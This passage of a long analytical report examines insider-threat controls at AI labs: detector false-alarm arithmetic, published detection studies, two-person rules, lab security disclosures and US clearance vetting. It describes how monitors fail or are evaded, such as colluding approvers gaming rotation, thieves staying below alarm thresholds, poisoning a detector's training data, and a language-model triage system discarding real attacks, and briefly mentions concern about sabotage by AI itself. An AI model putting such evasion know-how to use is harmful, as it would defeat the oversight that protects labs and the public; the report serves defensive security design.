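| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 99% |

Nobody knows which row describes a real lab. A lab has more control over the columns, because it can narrow its triggers or add a second check. For example, if an inquiry cleared 95 percent of the innocent people flagged and kept 90 percent of the guilty ones, the 63 suspects would shrink to about five, nearly half of them guilty. This only works if the investigators look at new evidence, because if they reread the same log they will probably repeat the detector's mistakes.

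The number of false flags also depends on the period the 2 percent rate covers. If it covers a whole year, 60 innocent people face questions. If the detector reassesses staff every month at the same rate, the lab has about 720 false flags a year to work through.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003). It covers a hypothetical polygraph screening of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, which is the same 1 in 1,000 rate as in the invented lab. It assumes the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and gives results for two settings.

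| Setting | Spies who fail | Innocent people who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Lenient, to spare innocent people | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

On the lenient setting, the polygraph's flags are correct about as often as the invented detector's, but it misses eight of the ten spies. The invented detector, with the 90 and 2 percent rates assumed above, is therefore a much better test than this polygraph, and 96 percent of its flags are still wrong.

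The National Research Council also explains why screening a workforce is harder than investigating a particular crime. The examiner has no event to ask about, so they have to ask generic questions, such as whether the person ever revealed classified information to someone unauthorized. Employees may not know whether a careless remark counts. Monitoring that tries to spot anyone who seems disloyal has a similar problem. A specific trigger is much easier to check, such as someone copying a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) without a matching request.

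Staff time is another reason to concentrate monitoring on the top levels. Two hours of log review per person per week takes 60 hours for the custodians, or 1.5 full-time analysts, and 6,000 hours for the whole company, or 150 analysts (one for every 20 employees). Under the illustrative schedule above, SenL-3 and SenL-4 would each need about 1.5 analysts as well, so about 4.5 analysts could cover the 500 people in the top three levels, before counting holidays and inquiries. If each inquiry took 20 hours, 63 flags would keep one more person busy for over seven months.

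### What detection tools have achieved

The 90 percent detection rate above is generous. The most realistic published test comes from Google. *Facade* (Kantchelian, Neo and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that the company has used since 2018. The detector learns which documents, database tables and internal sites people in a given role and team tend to open, and scores each access by how unusual it looks for that person.

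Fifteen Google employees volunteered to test Facade by acting as malicious insiders and looking for sensitive information outside their normal work. Some went after AI research, including model weights. Facade's task was to detect them among the real activity of more than 100,000 staff. Auditing the ten most suspicious people each day caught three or four of the fifteen attackers, assuming that analysts always recognize an attacker they audit.

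With so few attackers, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 5 to 50 percent. Still, finding even three people in a company that size with ten audits a day is impressive. The older methods tested for combining scores needed orders of magnitude more audits a day to do as well. But ten audits a day add up to 3,650 a year, nearly all of innocent people.

Kantchelian and colleagues write that Facade can't detect malicious actions that look just like the person's everyday work. This is its main weakness, and a serious one for a lab that wants to protect its weights. An interpretability researcher who opens payroll files will stand out, but a custodian who copies weights may not, because copying weights is part of the job. Facade also relies on knowing a person's coworkers and meetings, so it doesn't work for AI agents.

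More recent results mostly come from simulations. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) describes a simulation of Google's infrastructure with 200 employees and 26 types of attack. The attacks include weight theft, such as an employee running a personal job that loads the production checkpoint, and insiders using emergency privileges when there is no emergency. The full detection system combined rules, records of normal behavior and a language model, Gemini 4. It caught 61 percent of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, or about ten a year per employee.

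The detection rate fell to 17 percent on attack types that the system's rules had not been tuned for. In a separate test with ten times as many machines and people, the share of attacks found within a fixed budget of false alarms halved. Canale also tried the detection methods on a real log from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and the methods found the simulated intruders within budget only once. Simulations like these give the detector complete logs and tidy identity records, which a real lab may not have.

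The study also shows the risk of letting a language model decide which alerts people see. On its own, the model removed 90 percent of the false alarms it saw, but it also discarded 31 to 44 percent of the attacks. Results improved when a fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts and limited which of the others the model could close. The model then discarded none of the 25 attacks it ruled on in the main test, but it discarded four in a fresh test. A lab could apply the same rule by level and send every alert about SenL-4 and SenL-5 staff to a person.

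*RedChronos* (2025) reports that a language-model system at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, cut the log samples that engineers had to analyze by about 90 percent. This saves a lot of time, but it is safe only if the discarded samples contain no real thefts. Canale's figures are a good reason to check whether they do.

False alarms also vary widely between models. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) had ten language models search 51 days of simulated office records. Every model's final verdicts included both of the malicious or disgruntled employees. But in the period before anyone had misbehaved, DeepSeek v3.2 wrongly flagged one of 48 innocent employees, and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 39. The two models got the same score for their final verdicts, so a buyer comparing only those scores would miss the difference.

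Eight of the ten models also wrongly accused an employee called Chris. An insider had taken over Chris's account after a phone call, and the logs showed a strange login under Chris's name. Chris's usual devices were in use on the same day, and only Devstral 2 and Claude Opus 4.6 inferred from this that Chris was the victim. If the lab had suspended Chris's access based only on the software's accusation, Chris would have had to appeal to get it back.

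A third employee in the simulation left a secret key in a code change. Flynt's main detector escalates a case only after two warning signs, so it would miss this one. A single serious sign is therefore enough to set off the SenL-3 trigger in the table. The simulation covers only one company with three insiders, and newer models have since come out, so the exact rankings matter less than the spread.

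Many other test scores have little bearing on a real workforce. The detector in *LLMs for Zero-Shot Threat Detection via Structured Risk Indicators* (Alghamdi, Layeghy and Portmann, 2026) beat the previous best language-model detector by 11.4 percentage points on CERT, a widely used set of simulated office logs. But the test used only the logs of the 99 malicious users, so it couldn't measure how often the system would flag an innocent employee. Of the stretches of activity sampled, 46 percent contained something malicious, and the researchers warn that their precision figures reflect that proportion.

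CERT may also be too easy. Flynt notes that existing detectors averaged 0.99 out of 1 on it but only 0.83 on the newer simulated logs from *Chimera* (2025). A lab would have to measure the false-alarm rate for the calculation above using its own staff and logs.

### Rules that don't depend on trust

If a custodian's theft can look like normal work, the lab needs a way to prevent it that doesn't depend on detecting it. At the top level, the SL5 standard adds two rules of this kind, one for computer systems and one for rooms.

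The first is AC-3(2), dual authorization. At least one of the two people who approve an operation on the weights must be a SenL-5 custodian. Thiergart and colleagues consider this control especially important because private vetting can't reliably keep out a sophisticated adversary. The lab chooses which operations require dual authorization, with emphasis on covered models and the keys that protect them.

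The lab can enforce a two-person rule by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person's part works alone, or by using software that waits for two approvals. Splitting the key is safer, because whoever administers the approval software might be able to switch it off. NIST also advises labs to consider emergencies where waiting for a second person would endanger the public. A lab could require two people to copy or move a model but let one person shut it down.

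NIST suggests rotating these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. If custodians choose their own partners, two who are colluding can approve operations together whenever they like. If the system instead picks both approvers at random from the lab's 30 custodians, it will pick those two on average once in 435 operations, because 30 people can form 435 pairs.

Fixed pairs are also risky, even if the lab assigns them at random. The chance that the two colluders become partners is only 1 in 29, but if they do, they work together on every shift. With fixed pairs, a foreign intelligence service that recruited one custodian would also know whom to approach next.

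Two colluders can get around rotation if they are patient. Suppose one of them files a routine request every week and the system draws the second approver from the other 29 custodians. The accomplice would be drawn once every 29 weeks on average, and the chance of being drawn at least once in six months is about 60 percent. For the few operations that copy a whole model, the lab could require three custodians, so that no two could make the copy alone.

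Requiring two signatures also adds little protection if the second person approves everything without reading it. One of the suspicious events in Canale's simulation is a multi-person approval granted in seconds. A lab could easily measure how long its approvers take and how often they refuse.

Under PE-2(3), only SenL-5 holders may enter Red Zones, the hardened areas for protected information, without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 holders and visiting vendors, needs a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and the lab logs everything they do. To help enforce this, each entrance is a small chamber with interlocking doors and sensors that detect a second person slipping in behind the first.

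Keeping two custodians in one room around the clock takes 336 person-hours a week, or more than eight full-time staff. Three such rooms would take 25 of the invented lab's 30 custodians. The lab could save most of that time by locking and alarming the rooms when nobody needs to be inside.

The escort rule is harder to carry out, because the standard puts every part of the SL5 network inside Red Zones, including the places where people use it. Read literally, the standard puts the desks of most researchers who work on covered models in Red Zones. The invented lab has 470 people at SenL-3 and SenL-4. If they all worked on the network, each custodian would have to escort about 16 of them all day and couldn't follow what they were all typing.

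It would make more sense to apply the strict rule only to the Weight Enclaves, where the weights are in use, than to promote hundreds of researchers to SenL-5. With that many people at the top level, the lab could no longer watch them all closely. The SL5 Task Force may be moving toward this narrower rule, since its June revision of PS-3 refers to people with unescorted access to Weight Enclaves rather than to whole Red Zones.

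Monitoring is also easier inside the enclaves. Nobody may write and run code interactively there, so a custodian's log is mostly a list of known operations, which an analyst can compare with the approved requests. A physical limit on how fast data can leave the enclave still works if both approvers are dishonest. Larger transfers must leave on encrypted drives, so the people who carry those drives need to be monitored as closely as the people who use the enclave's computers.

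### People who gain access gradually

Light monitoring at the lower levels is reasonable only while the people there actually have little access. For example, a cluster engineer at a low sensitivity level might keep her administrator rights after an outage. Nothing in her behavior would look wrong, because she uses the rights to fix machines.

Whether account auditing catches her depends on how the lab does it. If an auditor checks a random 5 percent of the lower-level accounts each quarter, the chance of picking hers in three quarterly samples is only 14 percent. Software that compares every account's rights with its owner's level each night would find her the next morning without taking any analyst time, if the lab has an accurate list of the rights each job needs.

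Tools that learn what is normal are less reliable here. Facade gives a person's first visit to a resource a high suspicion score, but repeated visits gradually look less suspicious. Kantchelian and colleagues tested this by adding copies of the attacks to Facade's training data, labeled as normal activity. Facade could still find attacks after training on up to 16 copies, but with 256 copies it did worse than chance. The lab should therefore ask about new access when it first appears, before months of use make it look routine.

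Monitoring should also increase for a while when someone leaves the company, whatever their level. INSA considers dismissed employees a high risk immediately after they leave, and suggests adjusting the timing of their loss of access and monitoring more closely afterward. It also suggests using AI to read messages for signs of disengagement. That would produce many false alarms, because far more employees are disengaged than steal from their employers.

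### Monitoring the monitors

An insider-risk analyst can ignore alerts, look up a colleague out of curiosity, or tell a thief which thresholds to stay under. The lab should therefore log analysts' searches and require a second analyst's approval to close any alert about a custodian.

The lab can also plant fake incidents to see whether analysts notice them, much like the integrity tests that RAND recommends at SL4. A few tests give only a rough estimate of the analysts' detection rate. If they catch 18 of 20 planted cases, the true rate could still be anywhere from 68 to 99 percent.

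Administrators can often edit the logs of the machines they run, so the usual safeguard is to send a copy of each log immediately to separate storage that a different team controls. AC-3(2) lets the lab decide which commands need two people, so the lab could also require two people to delete logs or change alert rules.

PM-12 offers little help with monitoring executives, because in most companies all five departments it names ultimately report to the chief executive, who could quietly end an inquiry. US government practice goes somewhat further. Executive Order 13587, which ODNI (2011) includes among the founding documents for insider threat programs, requires agencies to designate a senior official and assess their own compliance. The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Minimum Standards* (2021) add an annual report, rules for handling and keeping records, and oversight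 reviews of whether the program follows policy and the law.

A lab could copy the oversight reviews by having an internal auditor report directly to a committee of the board. The committee would handle any case about the chief executive or the head of security. It would also see a list of every alert about an executive that the security team had closed. The auditor would need a contract that the chief executive can't end alone.

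## What AI labs disclose about staff access and monitoring

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, divides insiders into two groups based on their access to systems that process model weights. A footnote defines "basic" insiders as those without access to these systems, and "sophisticated" insiders as those who have standing access or can request temporary access.

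"Sophisticated" here describes the access an insider has or may request, not their skill. A new engineer who may request an hour on the right server is therefore a sophisticated insider, while a recruiter who used to write malware is a basic one. In the hypothetical lab of 3,000 people, the sophisticated group would include most of the 150 people at SenL-4 and SenL-5. If the 350 people at SenL-3 could also request temporary access, the group would more than triple, even if none of them ever made a request.

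### What ASL-3 promised

Anthropic's policy bases its security requirements on how dangerous a model could be. The AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. For those models, Anthropic promised to be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights.

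Anthropic's ASL-3 standard listed internal employees among the attackers it covered, but a footnote limited this to basic insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state. The commitment therefore left out the staff most able to steal the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand an insider, so ASL-3 and SL3 are not equivalent, despite their similar names.

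Before May 2025, Anthropic had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change. According to the changelog, the weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting around the model's safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic judged that they add little to the risk. With models that automate research, it was mainly worried about sabotage by the AI itself.

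The argument about weapons is flawed because a thief can post the weights online, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model. The risk from a small group of employees isn't negligible either. If 1 person in 1,000 is malicious, as in the invented lab, a group of 100 has about a 10 percent chance of including at least one. Anthropic may still have been right that jailbreaks were the bigger danger in 2025, since anyone with an account can attempt one.

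### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic's models run partly on other companies' machines, which led to a public argument about whether Anthropic was keeping its security commitments. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka pointed out that ASL-3 covers corporate espionage teams. He argued that these must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centers hold copies of the weights. An executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines.

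Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to its cloud environments, but that he couldn't discuss specific partnerships. Another Anthropic employee said the threat was out of scope because people with authorized access at a partner company are also insiders. Habryka objected that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that the wider reading would put 2,000 to 3,000 people in the sophisticated group, instead of the 50 to 100 that readers had expected.

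The employee had been thinking only of people authorized to access the weights, and doubted that there were thousands of them at partner companies. But the footnote refers to access to *systems that process* weights, and the employee couldn't find out why, even after asking around. The narrower reading also creates a problem for Anthropic, because it means Anthropic has to be highly protected against a data center manager who can reach the machines but has no authorization. The employee's impression was that it is, but Habryka thought this unlikely, and they didn't resolve the disagreement.

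Habryka has the better argument about the wording. The theft itself is less likely, and he estimated about a 6 percent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worthwhile within a year. The argument still matters for designing tiers because, on Habryka's figures, the top group is 20 to 60 times larger if it includes everyone who can reach the machines. A lab should count both the people with permission to read the weights and everyone who can reach the machines, because the larger group includes people like the cluster engineer, who could probably read the weights without permission.

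### What Anthropic describes doing

In a May 2025 report on how it had met the standard, Anthropic described practices that go further than its commitment because they apply to the people the footnote excludes. Any employee who needs access to the weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically.

Anthropic's rule is looser than the SL5 standard's dual authorization, which applies to individual operations. In Anthropic's description, a second person approves the access, and the first can then work until the approval expires. This difference matters more the longer an approval lasts, but the report doesn't include the duration.

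Limits on outgoing data are meant to slow a thief who is already inside. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected them to become strict enough "over time". It also described central security logs with automated analysis, alerts for unusual activity, and decoys to catch intruders.

In July 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* described the company as implementing two-party controls. Non-binding plans from October 2024, preserved on the policy page of Anthropic (2026), still listed temporary access with a colleague's approval among the planned controls, though many of the items on that list were already in place. Only the May 2025 report describes the approval system in operation. Implementation can evidently take nearly two years, so outsiders shouldn't take "we are implementing" to mean that a control is in place.

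The 2024 plans also included multiple clearance levels, separate permissions for each role, and research tools that give no direct access to weights. Anthropic's policy refers to "regular-clearance" employees, so the company has at least some clearance levels today. Since July 2026, Anthropic has promised to share its full Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, with at least 200 employees. Previously it shared them with all regular-clearance staff, who now get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic cites its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. The SenL scheme largely omits this kind of restriction on what staff may know.

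The May 2025 report's section on security measures doesn't mention background checks, rescreening or the number of people who may request access to the weights. These omissions are weak evidence about Anthropic's practices, because the section covers only some of the more than 100 new measures. According to the report, 5.2 percent of employees worked in security and related roles, just above the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range that Anthropic had expected to need. Anthropic's controls still had exceptions at the time, since the report lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as continuing work.

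### Anthropic's policy in 2026

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In version 3.4, effective July 8, 2026, it promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The new text drops the term "basic" insider, mentions "sophisticated" insiders only in the changelog, and defines no replacement terms. Anthropic also stopped writing fixed lists of controls for future models because it had found them too rigid. When it describes a protection in a Risk Report, it commits to either keeping the protection as described or reporting noteworthy changes.

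The strictest language on insiders comes from Anthropic and concerns AI that could replace its whole research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic says a developer of such AI should make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access couldn't use it to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls on everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Such controls would fill a gap in the SL5 standard, whose insider program reports to people the CEO can dismiss.

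But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it can't commit to following it alone. It makes two main exceptions. If it clearly leads the field, it will delay its own work as needed until it can make that kind of argument. If all its competitors at the frontier can show strong protections, it will delay until it matches them.

Anthropic's own plan for the same stage is to monitor more. Anthropic (2026) aims to move toward an "eyes on everything" state by January 1, 2027, with central records of all critical AI development and AI that searches them for worrying behavior by people and AI systems. This goal is part of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic treats as a set of public targets, not hard commitments. In Canale's simulation, a language model working alone discarded many of the attacks, which is a reason to have people check what such a system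 dismisses.

Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its roadmap goals by then, but the target date for its broad program of security improvements is July 1, 2027.

The next table sorts Anthropic's statements by how much they bind it.

| Measure | Kind of statement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| An insider risk program that ties access to job roles | Requirement of ASL-2, the lower standard | May 2025 |
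| Multiple clearance levels, with permissions for each role | Non-binding plan | October 2024 |
| A second person's approval for access to weights | Description of practice | May 2025 |
| Limits on how fast data can leave the weight systems | Description of practice, still preliminary | May 2025 |
| Maintaining or improving the ASL-3 protections | Commitment | July 2026 |
| AI analysis of central records for worrying behavior by insiders | Goal for January 2027 | October 2026 |
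| Controls that bind even the chief executive | Recommendation to the industry | July 2026 |

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the published safety policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Outside comparisons like this one mostly treat the companies as a group and look at their safety policies as a whole. They don't show who at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI can open a weight file, how long that access lasts, or whether the company checks the person's background first. Only the companies' own frameworks, model reports and security posts could answer those questions.

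The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices is the closest thing to a joint position. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum, and the brief draws on member firms' publications and discussions with their security experts. To deal with insiders, the Forum recommends giving people the least access they need and requiring several people to approve critical operations. It also recommends that firms keep permission records up to date, log and monitor user activity, label sensitive information, and train employees to hold each other accountable.

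The brief does not cover background checks, rescreening or grading jobs by sensitivity, so its personnel recommendations fall well short of RAND's SL3. The Forum adds that its recommendations may not suit every firm in every situation. The brief is therefore good evidence of what the members' security experts consider sensible, but not of what any particular member does.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, with Anthropic highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 51 percent, which means much of the shortfall is in practices that a competitor had already put in writing.

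Protection against theft is only a small part of these scores, which cover everything from identifying risks to board oversight. The scores also measure written commitments, so they depend on how specific a company's public framework is, not on how strict its rules for staff are. The study came out before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, so the 34 percent applies to the older version.

On oversight, seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time, and that outsiders can't judge such changes unless the company explains them. By that standard, Anthropic handled the 2025 exclusion of sophisticated insiders fairly well, because it published both the change and its reasons.

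### Which Security Level have the labs reached?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay published after Anthropic's Mythos model, puts frontier AI companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale and argues that this isn't enough for the most advanced models they use internally. The Institute for Security and Technology believes current best practice falls short of SL5, which is consistent with this estimate but would also fit any other level below SL5.

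An SL3 rating may overstate a lab's controls on staff. A lab could meet SL3 for network security without the background checks, repeated screening and caps on access that RAND recommends at that level. Anthropic's documents don't show whether it meets the staff requirements, and its formal commitment excluded the insiders RAND worries about most.

For AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends security roughly in line with SL4, but it does not claim in its policy to have reached that level. By October 2026, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security and had begun putting some of the necessary controls into use. Most of the effort went into measuring how much the restrictions slow people down. Anthropic did not focus on the corresponding physical controls, which SL5 would also need. In May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two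 years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future.

### How labs could tier outside evaluators

Labs also give outside evaluators access to test their models. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "sufficient access" for them without defining the term. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) propose a common scheme in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote the report for RUSI, a British defense and security research institute, with support from Google, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in all.

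They use three access levels from earlier research. The last column below matches these levels to the invented lab as an illustration and isn't part of their scheme.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | Comparable job at the lab |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | The model's answers and refusals, with basic documentation | Dangerous-capability tester, SenL-3 |
| AL2, grey-box | Also the probabilities behind each word, raw reasoning, some internal activity, and the ability to fine-tune | Between SenL-3 and SenL-4 |
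| AL3, white-box | Also the weights, architecture, training data and full development records | Interpretability researcher, SenL-4, or a custodian if the evaluator can copy the weights |

An evaluator can have different levels of access to different things, such as full access to evaluation results but permission to see only the model's answers. The report's access and risk matrix therefore rates the severity of each security risk for each type of access. The risks are theft of the model, learning enough to rebuild it, tampering with it, getting past its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen passwords or keys, and access that outlasts the evaluation. A lab would look up the risks of the access an evaluator needs and choose controls to match.

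The matrix is useful because even shallow access can be risky. Someone who sees only a model's answers can send a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the replies. Stolen passwords and access that was never revoked make every other risk worse, whatever the evaluator's original access level. Hurel and colleagues conclude that risk rises gradually and in several ways at once, so access can't simply be divided into safe black-box and dangerous white-box.

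In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. The leak shows the risk of granting the deepest level of access, since Meta had approved the recipients but couldn't control their copies.

The three levels measure depth of access, but a lab also needs to consider how dangerous the model is. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labeling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key (a password for programs), according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The contractors used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biology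 requests.

This comes from a press account of Anthropic's own report, which also says that nobody took weights or customer data and that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. The response was quick, but the route had been open for several weeks and came to light only through a tip. On the RUSI scale, the contractors may have had only AL1 access. An unfiltered model that capable calls for closer vetting and monitoring than AL1 suggests, which a lab could provide by raising an outsider's level whenever the safeguards are off.

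### How much a lab can safely publish

Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap, partly to avoid giving attackers too much information about its current protections. This is clearly right for some details. A thief who knew how much outgoing data sets off an alarm would stay just below that amount, and a foreign intelligence service would know whom to recruit if it knew who approves access to the weights.

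The argument for redacting the roadmap is weaker when the threat is an insider. Anthropic shares the unredacted version with all full-time employees, so a malicious employee can already read it. Sharing it has a good purpose, because honest employees can then object when practice falls short of the plan. But it also means the redactions hinder outside critics more than they hinder the people whom internal monitoring is supposed to catch.

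A lab could publish other figures that would help an attacker very little, such as how many people can request access to weights, the longest time an approval lasts, how often the second person refuses, and how many employees it rescreens each year. A spy who learned that 60 people qualify would still have to identify them. Outsiders could use that number to compare the lab with RAND's caps of 100, 50 and 20. Publishing it might also have shortened the argument about cloud providers, part of which ended in off-the-record comments.

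Security certificates provide some of the missing information. Anthropic holds several, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required outside audits. But these are general standards for companies that handle sensitive data, and meeting them doesn't show that a lab could stop one of its own researchers from taking a model.

A lab can also show the details to a few outsiders under a duty of confidentiality. METR did this kind of review for part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relies substantially on non-public evidence. METR saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, and it tries to mark where its conclusions depend on non-public material. The review was about AI research, but the same method would work for staff monitoring.

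Under its current policy, Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees parts of the policy, can also ask for one. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report almost unredacted, publish their findings and comment on whether the redactions were reasonable.

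The policy doesn't entitle these reviewers to see access logs or lists of permissions, so they could judge whether Anthropic's account of its monitoring is convincing but might not be able to verify it. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company with deeper access, could check more. Anthropic has committed to having them and plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support their access and protect their independence.

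## US security clearances and whether they can extend to AI labs

The SenL scheme takes position designation from the US government, whose rules are in Part 1400 of Title 5 of the Code of Federal Regulations. Agencies apply them through the Position Designation System, a standard set of questions about a job's duties. A lab could copy the ratings fairly quickly, but the background investigations depend on records and legal powers that private employers don't have.

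### How an agency rates a job

Federal risk ratings are low, moderate or high. *Personnel Vetting Basics*, a US government guide, gives a simplified scale for sensitivity. Jobs with no effect on national security are non-sensitive. Someone in a noncritical-sensitive job could do significant or serious damage to national security, someone in a critical-sensitive job exceptionally grave damage, and someone in a special-sensitive job "inestimable" damage.

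The two ratings together determine how deeply the government investigates. The government is cutting its investigation tiers from five to three, which will take several years.

| Rating of the job | Typical use | Old tier | New tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive, low risk | Ordinary office work | 1 | Low |
| Non-sensitive, moderate risk | Public trust positions | 2 | Moderate |
| Noncritical-sensitive, moderate risk | Secret and Confidential clearances | 3 | Moderate |
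| Non-sensitive, high risk | Public trust positions with more at stake | 4 | High |
| Critical-sensitive or special-sensitive, high risk | Top Secret clearances | 5 | High |

A systems administrator who can read and change every project on a supercomputer that an agency uses for defense research could give years of work to a foreign government or quietly corrupt that work. If the agency judges that this damage would be exceptionally grave, her job is critical-sensitive. That makes the job high risk by default and puts her in the old Tier 5, the most thorough investigation.

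Another administrator at the same agency runs its public website. He could take the site down or post false notices, but he can't damage national security, so his job is non-sensitive. The agency sets his risk level based on how many people the site serves and how closely a supervisor checks his work. He would probably be placed at moderate risk and Tier 2, even if he and the supercomputer administrator have the same job title.

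The supercomputer administrator gets the full investigation even if she never opens a classified file, because the federal system covers jobs that could affect national security "with or without access to classified information". This is a useful precedent for AI labs, whose weights are mostly unclassified.

The government wants fewer tiers so that vetted people can move between agencies more easily. A lab could probably manage with three depths of investigation too, since the March draft of the SL5 standard has only two.

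### From the form to the decision

Once the supercomputer administrator has a conditional job offer, she gives her fingerprints and fills in the original SF-86. Investigators check her answers against records and may interview her and people who know her well. A separate adjudicator reads their report and decides whether she passes.

The agency may let her start work earlier, based on a preliminary decision. Jobs in intelligence and law enforcement can also require a polygraph or a medical or psychological evaluation, and those cases take much longer.

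Adjudicators follow 13 guidelines on subjects such as allegiance, foreign influence, debt, drug use and misuse of computers. Each guideline lists facts that make a problem less serious. The SenL-5 candidate's $80,000 debt would count for much less if it came from medical bills and she has been paying it down than if it came from gambling losses she tried to hide. The significance of her brother's job at a foreign ministry would depend on which country he works for and how close the two of them are. An adjudicator who still has doubts must decide against her.

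A defense contractor's employee who is denied a clearance can contest the decision before an administrative judge. A lab that wanted to imitate the system fairly would need a similar appeal process, because a denial could end a researcher's career in frontier AI.

### What happens after someone is cleared

For decades, the government reinvestigated people with Top Secret clearances every five years and people with Secret clearances every ten. If someone with a Secret clearance went bankrupt in the second year of a cycle, investigators might not notice for another eight years. The government introduced continuous vetting to fix this, and it has now replaced periodic reinvestigations for contractors' staff.

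Cleared people must also report their own foreign travel and close relationships with foreigners, among other things. The federal rules on relationships are more practical than the SL5 standard. A person generally reports a continuing relationship once, and again only if it changes significantly, so the researcher who calls her family in Taiwan every weekend would file one report instead of fifty a year.

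Clearance checks only catch problems that leave a record or that the person reports honestly. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman, had a clearance and still posted classified documents online.

### The queue

Pending federal background investigations peaked at about 725,000 in 2018. They had fallen to roughly 220,000 by mid-2025, when a Top Secret case took around eight months.

AI labs would add little to this queue. If six labs the size of the invented one each sent their 150 people at SenL-4 and SenL-5 for investigation, those 900 people would equal about 0.4 percent of the mid-2025 backlog.

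The delay would be much worse for the labs than for the government. If the invented lab replaces six of its 30 weight custodians each year and every replacement waits eight months, an average of four posts would be empty or held by people without full vetting. The lab could hire custodians earlier or get priority for clearances, but giving AI labs priority would make other applicants wait longer.

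### What a private employer lacks

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) compares government investigations with the commercial checks that most technology companies buy, which typically cover only criminal records and past employment. A commercial check won't reveal that a candidate meets regularly with a foreign intelligence officer, or that somebody could blackmail them over a debt.

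A determined lab can do better than this by asking for a credit report and interviewing references, but it can't close the whole gap.

| | Federal investigators | A private lab |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence files | Can ask the agencies that hold them | No access |
| Police records | Can get criminal histories directly from police forces | Buys what is public, within the limits of state law |
| Personal questions | Have legal authority to ask in depth about debts, drug use and mental health treatment | Faces employment and privacy law on each of these |
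| Lying on the form | A federal crime, with up to five years in prison | Grounds for dismissal |

The threat of prison probably does more to keep ordinary applicants honest than to deter spies, who already risk much longer sentences. The penalty is useful against spies mainly because prosecutors can prove a lie on a form more easily than they can prove espionage.

The intelligence files matter most. If a foreign service invents an identity and backs it up with real documents and cooperative references, a lab's investigators may find nothing wrong, but an intelligence agency might recognize a reference's name. Labs are already seeing cruder attempts. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock market filing that people using false identities have applied for its jobs and will probably continue to.

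Constantin also reports, citing a Financial Times investigation, that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited from US intelligence for jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. These people know what to look for, but they can't bring their old agencies' files to the labs.

### Why a lab can't simply ask for clearances

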